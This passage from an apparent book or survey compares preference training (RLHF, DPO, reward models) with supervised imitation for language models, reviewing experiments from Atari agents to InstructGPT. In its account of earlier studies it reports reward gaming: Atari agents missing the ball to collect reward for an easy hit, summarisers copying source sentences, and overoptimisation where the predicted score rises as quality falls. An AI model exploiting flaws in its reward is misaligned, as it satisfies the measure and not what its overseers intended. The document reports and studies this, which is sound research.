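| 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.9% | 2% | 10% |
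| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

OpenAI's labellers ranked four to nine answers per prompt for InstructGPT, so if the model produced a good answer only 5% of the time, they would not have seen one on most prompts. This is less of a problem if the reward model learns from the prompts where a good answer did appear, because it can then give high scores to similar answers among thousands of samples that no labeller reads.

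A judge can't help with an answer that the model has zero probability of producing. Language models rarely assign a probability of exactly zero, but one in a billion has the same effect in practice. Collecting fresh comparisons on the model's latest answers doesn't remove this limit. According to *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), such methods remain "constrained by what the learner actually produces".

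A judge also needs to be more accurate when good answers are rare. If 5% of 1,000 answers are good, a judge who is right 95% of the time accepts about 48 good answers and about 48 bad ones. Half of the accepted answers are bad, although the share of good answers has still risen from 5% to 50%. If only 1% of the original answers are good, 84% of the accepted ones are bad.

The last step, making good answers more common, is the least doubtful because it follows from how RLHF re-weights answers. With $\beta = 1$, if good answers make up 5% of the model's output and their reward is 3 points higher than that of the rest, training raises their share to 51%. If the developer then collects new comparisons on the improved model's answers, four samples will include a good one 94% of the time.

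### Finding out what is wrong

Comparisons would have other advantages over demonstrations even if judging were as hard as writing. They show the model what to avoid, which Goldberg considers important for reasons from learning theory. A learner who sees only correct answers depends entirely on which ones the teacher chooses to show, and a careless or hostile teacher can leave out the examples that would have ruled out a wrong rule.

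For instance, every demonstration about medicines might concern an adult. A model could then learn to give everyone the adult dose, and nothing in the demonstrations would contradict it. If the model proposes that dose for a child, a labeller can expose the mistake by rejecting the answer. In Goldberg's version, even a hostile teacher can't hide a wrong rule from a learner who asks about it, as long as the teacher answers truthfully. He considers this part of the case for reinforcement learning, but probably less important than the argument about facts the model doesn't know.

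Since probabilities add up to one, SFT lowers the probability of everything the labeller didn't write, without distinguishing good alternatives from dangerous ones.

A developer might try to get negative examples for free by treating the model's own answers as the losers and the labellers' demonstrations as the winners, as a method called SPIN does. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, prove that a simple linear version of this makes the same update as SFT on average. The proof is short. The extra term averages the gradient of the log-probability over the model's own samples, and

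$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y) = \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

Lowering the probability of every answer in proportion to how often the model writes it changes nothing, so somebody has to judge which answers are bad.

Such judgements can make failed attempts useful. *Synthetic Data Generation & Multi-Step RL for Reasoning & Tool Use* (2025) reports that a model trained by reinforcement learning benefited from a mix of attempts with right and wrong final answers, but did best on data filtered by the quality of individual steps.

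### Recovering from a mistake

Developers can also collect comparisons on the model's own answers. In SFT, the model learns to predict each token after the labeller's earlier tokens, but when it answers a user, each new token follows tokens it generated itself. After one bad token, the model may be in a position that no demonstration covers, where it is more likely to make another mistake. A well-known example from robotics is a car that learns to steer from recordings of careful drivers, which contain few examples of how to get back from the edge of the road.

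Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell analysed the problem in 2010. Suppose a model makes a mistake with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step while it is on the demonstrator's path, and gets every step wrong after its first mistake. Over $T$ steps, the expected number of mistakes is about $\varepsilon T^2/2$ when $\varepsilon T$ is small. If the model recovered after each mistake, the expected number would be $\varepsilon T$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1\%$, a 100-token answer has about 4.9 expected mistakes without recovery and 0.1 with it. A 200-token answer has about 18.8 and 0.2.

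This is the worst case, but it shows why long answers could be affected most. In 2011, Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Bagnell proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". The developer runs the learner, asks the expert what to do in the situations the learner reached, adds the expert's responses to the training data, and trains again. Under certain assumptions, this makes mistakes grow roughly in proportion to the length of the task.

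DAgger uses demonstrations, so this benefit comes from training on the model's own outputs and doesn't require comparisons. A developer could get it by asking labellers to continue or correct the model's drafts. Comparisons between another model's answers don't provide it.

Swamy and colleagues doubt that this argument applies to language models. A car can steer back onto the road, but a language model can only add tokens, so it can't undo a bad one unless it has some way to backtrack. This seems right for short answers, but it is less convincing for models that reason at length before answering, since they can write that a step was wrong and try again.

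### Why the reward model adds no information

The reward model seems helpful because it can judge answers that nobody has compared, but it is puzzling how this could help. Suppose labellers make 10,000 comparisons. DPO trains the language model on only these comparisons, which makes it *offline* training. RLHF fits a reward model to the same comparisons and then uses it to score, say, a million new answers from the language model, which makes it *online*.

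No labeller sees any of those million answers. Their scores depend only on the 10,000 comparisons and on what the reward model had already learned, so they contain no new evidence about human preferences. Information theory has a general result of this kind, the data processing inequality, which says that processing data can lose information about their source but never add any. On this argument, using a reward model as an intermediate step can only hurt.

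Online training nevertheless tends to work better than offline training. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on mathematics with checkable answers and on open-ended instructions. Fully online training and a version that refreshed its data only periodically did about equally well, and both did much better than offline training.

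Swamy and colleagues sharpen the puzzle by proving that, under ideal conditions, the two routes end at the same model. In the simplest version, which leaves out the SFT model, a language model scores an answer by its log-probability, $r_\pi(y) = \log \pi(y)$. Assume that the reward model can represent exactly the same scoring functions. Both methods then minimise the same Bradley-Terry loss over the same set of functions, so both find the same best one, $\hat r(y) = \log \hat\pi(y)$. Reinforcement learning on this reward, with a bonus for keeping answers varied, leads to

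$$\pi_{\text{RLHF}}(y) = \frac{e^{\hat r(y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{\hat r(y')}} = \hat\pi(y).$$

This is the same model that direct training found. The result holds for any number of comparisons, whichever answers they cover. RLHF and DPO also produce the same model when the SFT model is included, as long as the language model can represent the solution and training finds it.

### Testing the explanations

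To find out why practice differs from theory, Swamy and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts. They used Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters and about 93,000 human comparisons. To rule out differences between algorithms, they trained with the DPO loss in both conditions and changed only the data.

The team trained the offline model on the human comparisons. For the online model, they sampled 25 summaries of each post, ranked them with a reward model, and used the best and worst as a new training pair. The reward model had started from the same SFT model and was trained on the same human comparisons. With GPT-4o as the judge, the online models' win rate was 10 to 12 points higher across several dataset sizes. Online training also improved a model already trained with offline DPO, with no new human data.

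The team then examined five explanations, some from earlier work and some their own.

| Proposed explanation | What Swamy and colleagues say against it |
|---|---|
| Feedback on a model's own answers is worth more | The feedback comes from a reward model trained on the old comparisons, so it isn't clear how it would help |
| Offline training doesn't keep the model close enough to the SFT model | Both conditions used the same penalty, and the gap remained |
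| Additional examples make optimisation easier | Nearly tripling the online data with new prompts barely changed the win rate |
| Reward models make better use of varied data | Online training still improved the DPO model when all the data came from one source |
| Reward models generalise better to unfamiliar answers | They do, but they were already more accurate on familiar kinds of answer, which needs its own explanation |

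The single-source experiment fits Swamy and colleagues' explanation less well than they suggest. In that experiment, the SFT model wrote all the summaries, GPT-4o labelled them, and online training that started from the SFT model only matched offline DPO. The human comparisons in the main experiment had involved summaries from many models, so part of the 10 to 12 points may come from training on the model's own summaries. Swamy and colleagues find the tie unsurprising, because both conditions trained on the same sort of summaries with labels from different judges. They also say that they can't conclusively rule out the other factors.

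### Their explanation: simple verifiers

Swamy and colleagues hypothesize that judging a summary is simpler than writing one, and that a neural network needs fewer examples to learn a simple function, even if it could represent a complicated one. They illustrate the difference with a maze. Judging a route only requires checking that it reaches the exit without going through a wall, while producing one requires knowing which way to turn at every point. A network might learn to judge routes from a few comparisons, but learning the turns directly would take examples from all over the maze.

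On this view, fitting the reward model finds a simple rule for scoring answers, and reinforcement learning then finds the behaviour that rule implies. DPO has to find that behaviour directly from the comparisons, so its search includes many models that no simple rule would favour. This is consistent with the information argument, because reinforcement learning adds no evidence about preferences. It does a calculation that offline training would otherwise have to learn from more data. With unlimited comparisons, the advantage of reinforcement learning should disappear.

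One might still ask why DPO faces the harder problem when a reward can be converted into a model and back. A reward model reads a finished answer. DPO builds its score from the probability of each token, and the right probability for a token depends on everything that might follow it. If $s$ is the text so far and $a$ is the next token, its value in the simple version above is

$$Q(s,a) = \log \sum_{y \text{ beginning with } s,a} e^{r(y)}, \qquad \pi(a \mid s) \propto e^{Q(s,a)}.$$

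The value of opening a summary with "My" depends on the quality of every summary that begins with "My". Computing these values from the reward takes reinforcement learning, but once they are known, an exponential and a rescaling turn them into the model's probabilities. So DPO learns something equivalent to the finished behaviour and can't avoid the difficulty of learning it.

When the team used reward models to pick the best of several summaries, reward models much smaller than the summariser did nearly as well as ones of equal size, and much larger ones did no better. This suggests that judging these summaries is fairly simple.

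The hypothesis also predicts that the online advantage will vanish where judging is no simpler than writing. When the team asked for two-word summaries, online training added only about 1 percentage point to the offline model's win rate. The team then rewarded full-length summaries by ROUGE-L, which measures how much of a reference summary's wording appears in the same order. Judging by this metric requires knowing the reference summary, and anyone who knows it can copy it. Online training brought no improvement, but another pass of offline training helped slightly, so the model hadn't reached its limit.

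Both tests came out as predicted, but neither is decisive. Two-word summaries also leave almost no room for errors to compound. In the ROUGE-L test, the reward model had to guess the reference wording from one pair of summaries per post, so its scores would probably have been poor guidance whichever theory was correct. All the experiments used fairly small models and one kind of task. Swamy and colleagues claim only that this hypothesis had the least evidence against it.

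### Replies and rival accounts

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, challenge part of this explanation. A model trained with DPO can also serve as a judge, because it scores an answer by how much more probable the answer has become since training began. Such judges tend to be less accurate than ordinary reward models. Razin and colleagues prove that a model can learn to recognise good answers without learning to generate them, which counts against the idea that these judges are less accurate because they must learn to do both.

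This is because the score depends on the *change* in probability. If training makes a correct answer ten times as probable, from $10^{-30}$ to $10^{-29}$, the score rises noticeably, but the model will still never produce that answer in practice.

They demonstrated this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking such a route is easy, but finding one is hard in general for any known method. After training on pairs of correct and incorrect routes, a model of this kind picked the correct route in 99.3% of test pairs, slightly more than an ordinary reward model's 98.0%, but it generated no correct routes.

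Razin and colleagues instead attribute the difference to wording. An ordinary reward model scores an answer from the network's internal representation of it, which tends to reflect meaning, while DPO's score depends on the particular tokens. They trained small models to prefer four sentences that expressed agreement to four that expressed disagreement, then tested them on paraphrases. The ordinary reward models were right every time. The DPO-style models were right about 2% of the time, so training had taught them to prefer disagreement when the sentences were reworded. When the subject changed and not just the wording, DPO-style models did as well as the ordinary reward models or better.

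This is a serious objection to the claim that DPO's judgements are worse *because* generating is hard. It doesn't weaken the case for a separate reward model, and arguably strengthens it, because an ordinary reward model extends labellers' judgements to new wording much better than DPO does. The Hamiltonian result also shows that good judgement isn't enough when a model never produces good answers, since even a nearly perfect judge would have had no correct route to reward.

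*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) finds that whether RLHF or DPO works better depends on which part of the system is too weak. Even with unlimited data, RLHF does at least as well as DPO if the reward model is adequate but the language model can't represent the ideal behaviour. If the reward model is inadequate but the language model is not, DPO does at least as well as RLHF. If both are inadequate, either method can do better. The team saw the first two patterns in experiments with a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model.

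They prove that reward models have an advantage when data is limited, using a two-token task where only $k$ out of $d$ features affect people's preferences. With $n$ comparisons, the reward model's squared error can be as low as about $k \log d / n$, while DPO's is about $d/n$. For 50 relevant features out of 1,000, the reward model's error would be about a third of DPO's, ignoring constants. In this task the reward is simple but the ideal behaviour isn't, much as Swamy and colleagues suppose.

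Differences in style also make imitation less efficient. Goldberg isn't convinced by the familiar complaint that SFT punishes equally good answers with different wording, since SFT works well in practice. But Setlur and colleagues, in *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL Is Suboptimal*, prove a related result about models that solve problems step by step. Training with a verifier scales better than copying solutions when correct solutions vary in length and style. *Learn from What We HAVE* (2025) restates the result in terms of the number of examples, $n$. The shortfall from imitating varied experts shrinks no faster than $1/\sqrt{n}$, compared with $1/n$ for learning a verifier. A hundred times more data would then reduce the first shortfall by a factor of at most 10 and the second by a factor of 100.

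*Humanline* (2025) offers another explanation for the online advantage, based on human perception, and presents it as complementary to the theoretical ones. The advantage may also shrink as models grow. In *Aletheia* (2026), which trained models to judge code, online training beat offline DPO by 23.27 points with 1.5 billion parameters and by 6.65 points with 14 billion. Neither result settles whether simple verifiers cause the advantage. The 2026 conference version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* keeps that hypothesis and restates it as a claim that the two-stage method needs less data.

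### Four hard cases

All this assumes that labellers' comparisons are good enough to learn from. Whether people can judge answers better than they can write them depends heavily on the task.

The argument that judging is easier than writing fits jokes best. Few people can write a good joke on demand, but nearly everyone knows at once whether a joke amuses them. If the developer wants jokes that people like, a labeller's reaction is direct evidence of success, and the labeller doesn't have to check any facts. Labellers will disagree, though, and a reward model that averages their tastes may give higher scores to jokes that nobody minds than to jokes that some people love.

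Finding a long proof can take years, and checking it may take days. But the checker needs most of the same training as the author, and one false step can ruin the whole proof. A reader who misjudges 1% of steps has only a 13% chance of getting all 200 steps of a proof right. For a mathematician the gap is still large. A labeller who can't follow the argument could judge only how the proof looks. (If the proof is in a formal language, a program can check it.)

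It is easy to run a program on one input and see whether the output is right, but harder to check that it works on every input. If a flaw affects one input in 10,000, 100 random tests have about a 1% chance of finding it. To find it deliberately, a labeller has to think of a case the programmer missed, which takes much the same skill as writing the program correctly. Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point in a network once and return to the start, have the same asymmetry. A proposed route is easy to check, but no known method can quickly confirm, for every network, that no such route exists.

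Medical advice can be even harder to judge. If one answer puts the daily limit for paracetamol at 4 grams and another puts it at 8, a labeller who doesn't know the limit can't choose between them just by reading. Looking up the limit is still quicker than writing the whole answer. For a patient with liver disease who takes three other drugs, the worst fault may be an interaction that the answer doesn't mention. To notice the omission, the labeller would have to know roughly what a good answer contains. The patient's outcome would be better evidence, but it comes too late for the labeller to use.

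Leike and colleagues recognised that judging an answer isn't always easier than producing one. Someone who can tell that "yes" is the right answer to a yes-or-no question has already answered it. They argue that judging is easier if the user also wants an explanation, since explanations are typically easier to judge than to produce. This is true of a short calculation, but it helps with medical advice only if the labeller can check the explanation's claims.

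Judging an answer can also be harder than writing one. A programmer can often write ten lines that they understand faster than they can find the flaw in two hundred lines written by someone else. For a task like this, one careful demonstration could be more useful than several comparisons.

### Measuring the gap

Few studies directly measure whether people judge answers better than they write them. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) comes closest. It compared people with models at producing text and images and at picking out the right ones. Models often outperformed people at producing but did worse at judging, which supports having people judge what models write. But the study also found that people's ability to judge was more closely tied to their ability to produce than GPT-4's was. If this holds for labellers, those who write the worst demonstrations may often make the least reliable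 comparisons too.

That study doesn't show how much better one person judges than writes. To measure that, researchers would ask the same people to write answers and to choose between answers on the same prompts, then score their answers and their choices against an independent standard.

There is more evidence about models, and it is mixed. *The Generative AI Paradox on Evaluation* (2024) had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and PaLM-2 mark other models' answers to questions they had answered correctly. They scored only 80–90%. On questions they had got wrong, they accepted 73–89% of other models' correct answers. They may have recognised answers they couldn't produce, but a judge that accepts nearly everything would get a similar result. Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study a well-known inconsistency in which models generate an answer and then call it invalid when asked to check it.

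*Mind the Gap* (2024) measured how much a model's answers improve when the model filters them by its own verdicts. Filtering almost never helped small or early models, including Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, even though they could solve a fair number of the problems. It consistently helped larger models when they wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict, but some of them got no benefit without doing so. Relative to the room for improvement, the improvement from filtering grew with the amount of computation used in pretraining.

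Results from training fit this pattern. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) trained models on a model's pairwise judgements of their writing. After training, the 0.6-billion-parameter model beat its starting version 54.6% of the time, and the 14-billion-parameter model did so 75.2% of the time. In *ReSyn* (2026), a language model supplied either answers to problems or programs that check answers, and accuracy rose faster with the programs. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) found that reinforcement learning with a 20-billion-parameter judge outperformed SFT on answers from a 120-billion-parameter model, especially in mathematics. This is close to the comparison of interest, between a weaker judge and a stronger writer, although reinforcement learning also had the benefit of training on the model's own outputs.

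However, a weak judge has limits. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) tried to improve a 1.7-billion-parameter judge by training it on its own responses. Its accuracy hardly changed, and the model that learned from it did no better than before. The same training made a 32-billion-parameter judge about 10% more accurate. The researchers conclude that the judge needs to be more capable than the model it trains. If the same were true of human labellers, their comparisons would be least useful on tasks where models already outperform them.

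## How preference training developed and how it compared with imitation

The researchers who developed preference training were responding to two problems. People demonstrate some tasks badly or can't do them at all, and nobody can write some goals as a formula for a computer to maximise. Only the first problem counts against imitation. The second is a reason to involve people, but it doesn't settle whether they should write examples or judge outputs, because someone who can't define a good summary may still be able to write one.

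### A backflip that nobody could demonstrate

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to train robots for jobs like scrambling an egg. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, they warned that a simple formula over the robot's sensor readings might reward the wrong behaviour. They also pointed out that people can't easily demonstrate a movement for a robot with many joints and a body unlike their own, though they may recognise the right movement when they see it.

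In their experiments, a person watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the one closer to the goal. The team fitted a reward model to these choices under the Bradley-Terry assumption, allowing for a 10% chance that the person chose at random. Reinforcement learning then trained the agent to maximise the predicted reward, while the person kept comparing clips of its latest behaviour. When the team instead collected all the comparisons at the start, agents playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless rallies.

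On eight simulated robotics tasks, training on 700 comparisons nearly matched reinforcement learning on the true reward. The seven Atari games were harder. With 5,500 human comparisons, the agent learned a good deal in most of them but never got past the first level of Q*bert. In the best-known result, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which the researchers made themselves in under an hour.

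The backflip is a good example of a task that people can judge but not perform. But the paper measures success against reinforcement learning with the true reward and has no imitation baseline. It therefore shows that a few hours of comparisons can train an agent, but not whether a few hours of demonstrations would work better or worse.

### Nine Atari games with both kinds of label

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) combined preference training with demonstrations. An expert game tester recorded three to nine episodes of each of nine games. The agent first imitated these recordings, then trained on a reward model that learned from comparisons of short clips. With about 1,100 comparisons, it beat an agent trained only by imitation in seven of the nine games.

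The winning agent had both demonstrations and comparisons, so that result doesn't show that comparisons are better. Comparisons alone produced no progress in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. These games rarely award points, so an agent without demonstrations seldom does anything worth preferring. In most runs, a program replaced the human labeller and chose whichever clip had scored more points. This removed human error from the comparisons but not from the demonstrations.

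The paper's appendices give enough figures to compare some of the agents with the person they learned from. Each agent in this table learned from 6,800 comparisons provided by the program. The agents in the last column also learned from pairs in which a clip from the demonstrations was automatically preferred to a clip of the agent's early play.

| Game | Demonstrator's average score | Comparisons only | Demonstrations and comparisons |
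|---|---|---|---|
| Enduro | 641 | 1,600 | 1,200 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 19 |
| Breakout | 38 | 100 | 85 |
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 3,000 | 4,100 |
| Q*bert | 89,210 | 5,800 | 14,000 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 1,000 | 500 |

An agent trained only on comparisons outperformed the demonstrator in games where the demonstrator was weak. In Enduro, a driving game, the demonstrations hurt the agent's performance. These results, at the top of the table, fit the complaint about bad demonstrations quite well, though Breakout scores varied a lot between runs and the team claims better-than-human play only for Pong and Enduro.

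The tester was very good at Q*bert, but even the agent trained on both demonstrations and comparisons reached less than a sixth of the tester's score. Imitation seems to have failed there because the agent couldn't reproduce a good performance, perhaps because small mistakes led it into positions the recordings didn't cover. A better demonstrator wouldn't have fixed that, so when comparisons beat imitation, the cause may be the learner rather than the demonstrator.

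The team also ran the combined method with real contractors in place of the program. Results were similar in most games, better in Beamrider, and clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. The contractors mislabelled 5–10% of the pairs, which seriously harmed results only in Montezuma's Revenge. They also made systematic errors in judgement, rewarding things that the games don't. In Pong and Breakout, they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent could sometimes gain reward by missing the ball and then making an easy hit at the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, they marked down clips in which the character died, and the agent became passive.

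### A robot arm that people struggled to steer

A study with a real robot gives a clear example of bad demonstrations. In *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019) asked 15 people to teach a robot arm to reach a target while avoiding a block and staying close to the table. Participants had to demonstrate the task by steering the arm from a keyboard, which many found difficult.

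The robot didn't copy their movements directly. It used *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers a reward from demonstrations and then trains the robot to maximise it. Suppose the reward of a movement $\xi$ is $w \cdot \Phi(\xi)$, where $\Phi$ measures features such as distance from the target, height above the table and distance from the block, and $w$ says how much each one matters. If people are more likely to demonstrate movements with a higher reward, then after $n$ demonstrations the team's estimate of $w$ is

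$$P(w \mid \xi_1, \dots, \xi_n) \;\propto\; P(w)\, \exp\Big(\beta\, w \cdot \sum_{i=1}^{n} \Phi(\xi_i)\Big).$$

Here $\beta$ measures how well people demonstrate what they want. When $\beta$ is low, much of what they do counts as noise. Comparisons can then update the same estimate, because each choice between two movements is also evidence about $w$.

Each participant trained the robot twice, once with a system that learned from five demonstrations and once with DemPref, which learned from one demonstration and 15 comparisons. Participants then watched the robot carry out the task with each learned reward. They significantly preferred DemPref, both for how well the robot did the task and as a system they would use again ($p = 0.0201$ for each question). But they didn't find it significantly easier to use. Some complained that the computer took about 45 seconds to generate each pair of movements,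 and one found it hard to tell what they were being asked to compare.

The two systems were not quite evenly matched. The team chose five demonstrations for one and the mixture for the other because a simulated user reached similar accuracy with both. Real people make keyboard errors that a simulated user doesn't, so their five demonstrations were probably less informative than the team assumed. Those errors fairly reflect the difficulty of the task, but they make the result depend on how hard the controls were to use.

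Besides steering, another cause of failure was that the reward learned from demonstrations in several cases put too much weight on avoiding the block. When the team moved the block nearer to the robot for a test, the robot didn't try to reach the target. People's demonstrations had shown that they wanted to keep clear of the block, but not how much risk they would accept to get the job done. People can express that by choosing between a cautious failure and a slightly risky success.

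The follow-up, *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020), proves that, under its assumptions, a robot learns most by collecting demonstrations before comparisons. This order helps because the robot chooses each pair based on what it has already learned. Demonstrations give it a rough idea of the goal, so it can use the comparisons to settle the details that remain unclear. Developers usually train assistants in the same order, with SFT before preference training, although they arrived at it for more practical reasons.

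### Summaries that copied the article

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to language. They were mainly concerned with tasks whose goals are hard to specify, where demonstrations are missing or too few and no formula captures quality. They started with a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Labellers working for Scale AI picked the best of four continuations of a text.

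Preference training needed very little data for simple matters of style. After a model was trained on 5,000 human choices about which continuation was the most "positive and happy", labellers preferred its text to the original model's 88% of the time. They also preferred it 77% of the time to text from a model trained on the scores of an automatic sentiment classifier. The classifier had learned from product reviews, so this is decent evidence that people's judgements captured something that an off-the-shelf classifier missed. The experiment doesn't show how preference training compares with imitation, because nobody wrote demonstrations of happy text.

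Summarisation did provide a comparison with imitation. One dataset consisted of Reddit posts, each with the author's own summary under the heading "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read"). The other was CNN/Daily Mail, the CNN/DM dataset of news articles and their bullet points. The team ran SFT on these summaries to get a baseline, and separately trained the original model on 60,000 human choices. These are the percentages of contests that the preference-trained model won:

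| Opponent | Reddit | CNN/Daily Mail |
|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 97% | 80% |
| Human-written reference | 96% | 84% |
| First three sentences of the text | 45% | 40% |

The preference-trained model had learned little about summarising beyond copying sentences. On Reddit posts, 71% of the sentences in its summaries came whole from the source, and on news articles 98% did. It did choose what to copy, and usually skipped greetings and other preambles. Labellers preferred its summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time, but the first three sentences of the source beat it. Those three sentences also beat the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model 97% of the time on Reddit posts, so the preference-trained model's win over SFT is better evidence of what these labellers rewarded than of which training method is better.

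The team noted that copying is an easy way to be accurate, and that the instructions told labellers to penalise inaccuracy without mentioning copying. When the researchers checked 30 summaries from each dataset, the copying model was accurate in 26 and 29 cases, and the SFT model in only 8 and 19. Accuracy could therefore explain why labellers preferred the copying model to the SFT model, but not why they preferred copied text so strongly to the human-written references. The researchers suspected that many labellers mostly checked whether a summary was copied, since this is a quick way to confirm that it is accurate.

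The researchers and labellers had been looking for different things. On Reddit posts, two researchers picked the same summary out of four about 60% of the time, but a researcher and a labeller did so only 46% of the time (guessing would give 25%). Ziegler and colleagues warned that it is "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same people whose choices trained it. The model will have learned the shortcuts those people take when judging, and they will keep rewarding it for them.

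### Summaries that labellers preferred to people's own

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) responded to both problems. It also objects to imitation directly, because the SFT loss does not distinguish serious errors from trivial ones and rewards the model for copying poor demonstrations as well as good ones.

To bring the labellers' standards closer to their own, the researchers trained them, answered their questions in a shared chat room, and dismissed the weakest. Before comparing two summaries, labellers also had to write down what each seemed to mean without seeing the post, which exposed summaries that made sense only to someone who already knew the story. On one set of comparisons, labellers then agreed with researchers about as often (77%) as researchers agreed with one another (73%).

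"Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback" used Reddit posts whose writers had included their own summaries of 24 to 48 tokens. The researchers trained reward models on 64,832 human comparisons of summaries, then used them to train language models with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters. Labellers preferred the smaller model's summaries to the posters' own 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised fine-tuned model ten times its size.

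The SFT models were reasonable baselines. The team always took their most likely tokens, which gave them some of the benefit that a low temperature can bring. Even so, they did slightly worse than the people they imitated, as expected from the simple argument for a ceiling. Labellers rated each summary from 1 to 7, and gave a 7 to 23% of the posters' summaries, 20% of those from the 6.7-billion-parameter SFT model, and 45% of those from the preference-trained model of the same size.

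The preference-trained models wrote longer summaries, which can cover more of the post, and length explained about a third of the larger model's advantage over SFT. After the team adjusted for length, labellers still preferred that model's summaries to the posters' own about 65% of the time. The reward model also learned to favour longer summaries. When labellers had improved a summary by shortening it, the larger reward model chose the improved version 63% of the time, compared with 76% for people.

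The team also found, using an earlier reward model, that light training improved the summaries, but heavier training made them worse in the labellers' judgement even as the predicted score kept rising. This problem is called overoptimisation. SFT on demonstrations avoids it because SFT has no score to exploit.

The result is much stronger evidence than the copying experiment, but it concerns a particular kind of demonstration. Like the people who wrote the news bullet points, the people who wrote these "TL;DR" lines were writing for readers who could see the full text. One example from the paper reads, "First date after 3 years in a relationship, going to the beach, terrified." It leaves out the post's statement that its author had never been on a proper date. Labellers who had spent weeks learning what a good summary is judged summaries better than these posters wrote them, but they might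 also have written better ones. The experiment can't separate the advantage of judging from the advantage of training and paying people to do the job carefully.

### Demonstrations written for the purpose

Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) came closer to a fair comparison of the two methods in *WebGPT*. They trained versions of GPT-3 to answer open-ended questions, mostly from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", using a text-based web browser. Contractors supplied about 6,000 demonstrations, in which they used the same browser to research a question and wrote an answer with supporting quotations. They also compared about 21,500 pairs of answers. The quotations were partly meant to make hard judgements easier by letting labellers check claims against them.

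In 56% of comparisons, labellers preferred the best model's answers to those written by the demonstrators it had imitated. The margin was much smaller than in the Reddit experiment, as one would expect when competent people write demonstrations specifically for training.

The best WebGPT system used the largest supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model without reinforcement learning. It sampled 64 answers to each question and kept the one that the reward model scored highest. Labellers preferred its answers to single answers from the SFT model 68% of the time, compared with 58% for a model trained with reinforcement learning. So most of the benefit came from the human judgements and didn't depend on the more complicated training, although sampling 64 answers takes 64 times as much computation per question.

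InstructGPT is the most important test for assistants because its prompts were mostly ordinary requests from users of OpenAI's service. Ouyang and colleagues wanted a model that follows instructions helpfully, honestly and safely, a goal that nobody can write as a formula. Their demonstrations came from about 40 contractors who had passed a screening test, so there was less reason to expect poor ones than with the demonstrations from Reddit.

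Preference training clearly helped at equal size. The largest InstructGPT model won about 73% of head-to-head comparisons with the SFT model, which also had 175 billion parameters. Labellers even preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. People often cite this second result as evidence for RLHF, but GPT-3 had had no SFT either, so the result doesn't separate the effect of preference training from that of SFT.

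The team also addressed part of the problem Ziegler and colleagues had warned about. A separate group of contractors, who had produced none of the training data, judged some of the answers and had similar preferences. That makes it unlikely that InstructGPT had merely learned the habits of 40 individuals. But the new contractors came from the same companies and read the answers under the same conditions. If people in general tend to reward a confident tone or a longer answer, both groups would do so.

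### What equal effort would buy

In all these language experiments, more human work went into the preference-trained model than into the SFT model, and people hired for the same project usually judged which model was better.

| Study | Demonstrations | Comparisons | Who judged the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | Existing summaries, many more than 60,000 | 60,000 choices among four | Labellers from the same company |
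| Stiennon and colleagues | Over 100,000 posters' own summaries | 64,832 | The project's labellers |
| WebGPT | About 6,000 | About 21,500 | The project's contractors |
| InstructGPT | About 13,000 prompts | About 33,000 prompts, several answers to each | The project's labellers and a separate group |

The number of examples alone doesn't determine what a fair match would be, because the Reddit summaries were free to the researchers while the comparisons took thousands of hours of labellers' time. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge that the expense kept them from collecting an equivalent amount of high-quality demonstrations, and they leave that test to future work. Without it, it is unknown whether those hours would have helped as much if the same labellers had spent them writing summaries.

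Testing how well a model could do this task when trained on good demonstrations alone would probably have been feasible. If a comparison takes three minutes and a careful summary takes ten, the 64,832 comparisons would take about 3,200 hours, in which the same people could write about 19,000 summaries. That is more than enough for SFT, given how well LIMA performed with 1,000 demonstrations.

Human time is easier to work out for the Atari games. Ibarz and colleagues assume 750 comparisons an hour, and the recorded demonstrations run at 15 steps a second. At those rates, the demonstrations took 12 to 84 minutes per game, while the sets of comparisons would take a person from an hour and a half to about nine hours. Every agent that learned from comparisons therefore used more human time than the one that only imitated. Still, more recordings might not have closed the gap in scores, since agents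 trained on comparisons and half of the demonstrations scored about as well as agents trained on comparisons and all of the demonstrations.

In the same experiments, agents that started from demonstrations typically needed half as much human time to reach a given score as agents that had only comparisons. Ibarz and colleagues attribute this partly to how little information comparisons convey, only a few hundred bits an hour. An hour of play was therefore a good use of human time, even though imitation alone performed badly.

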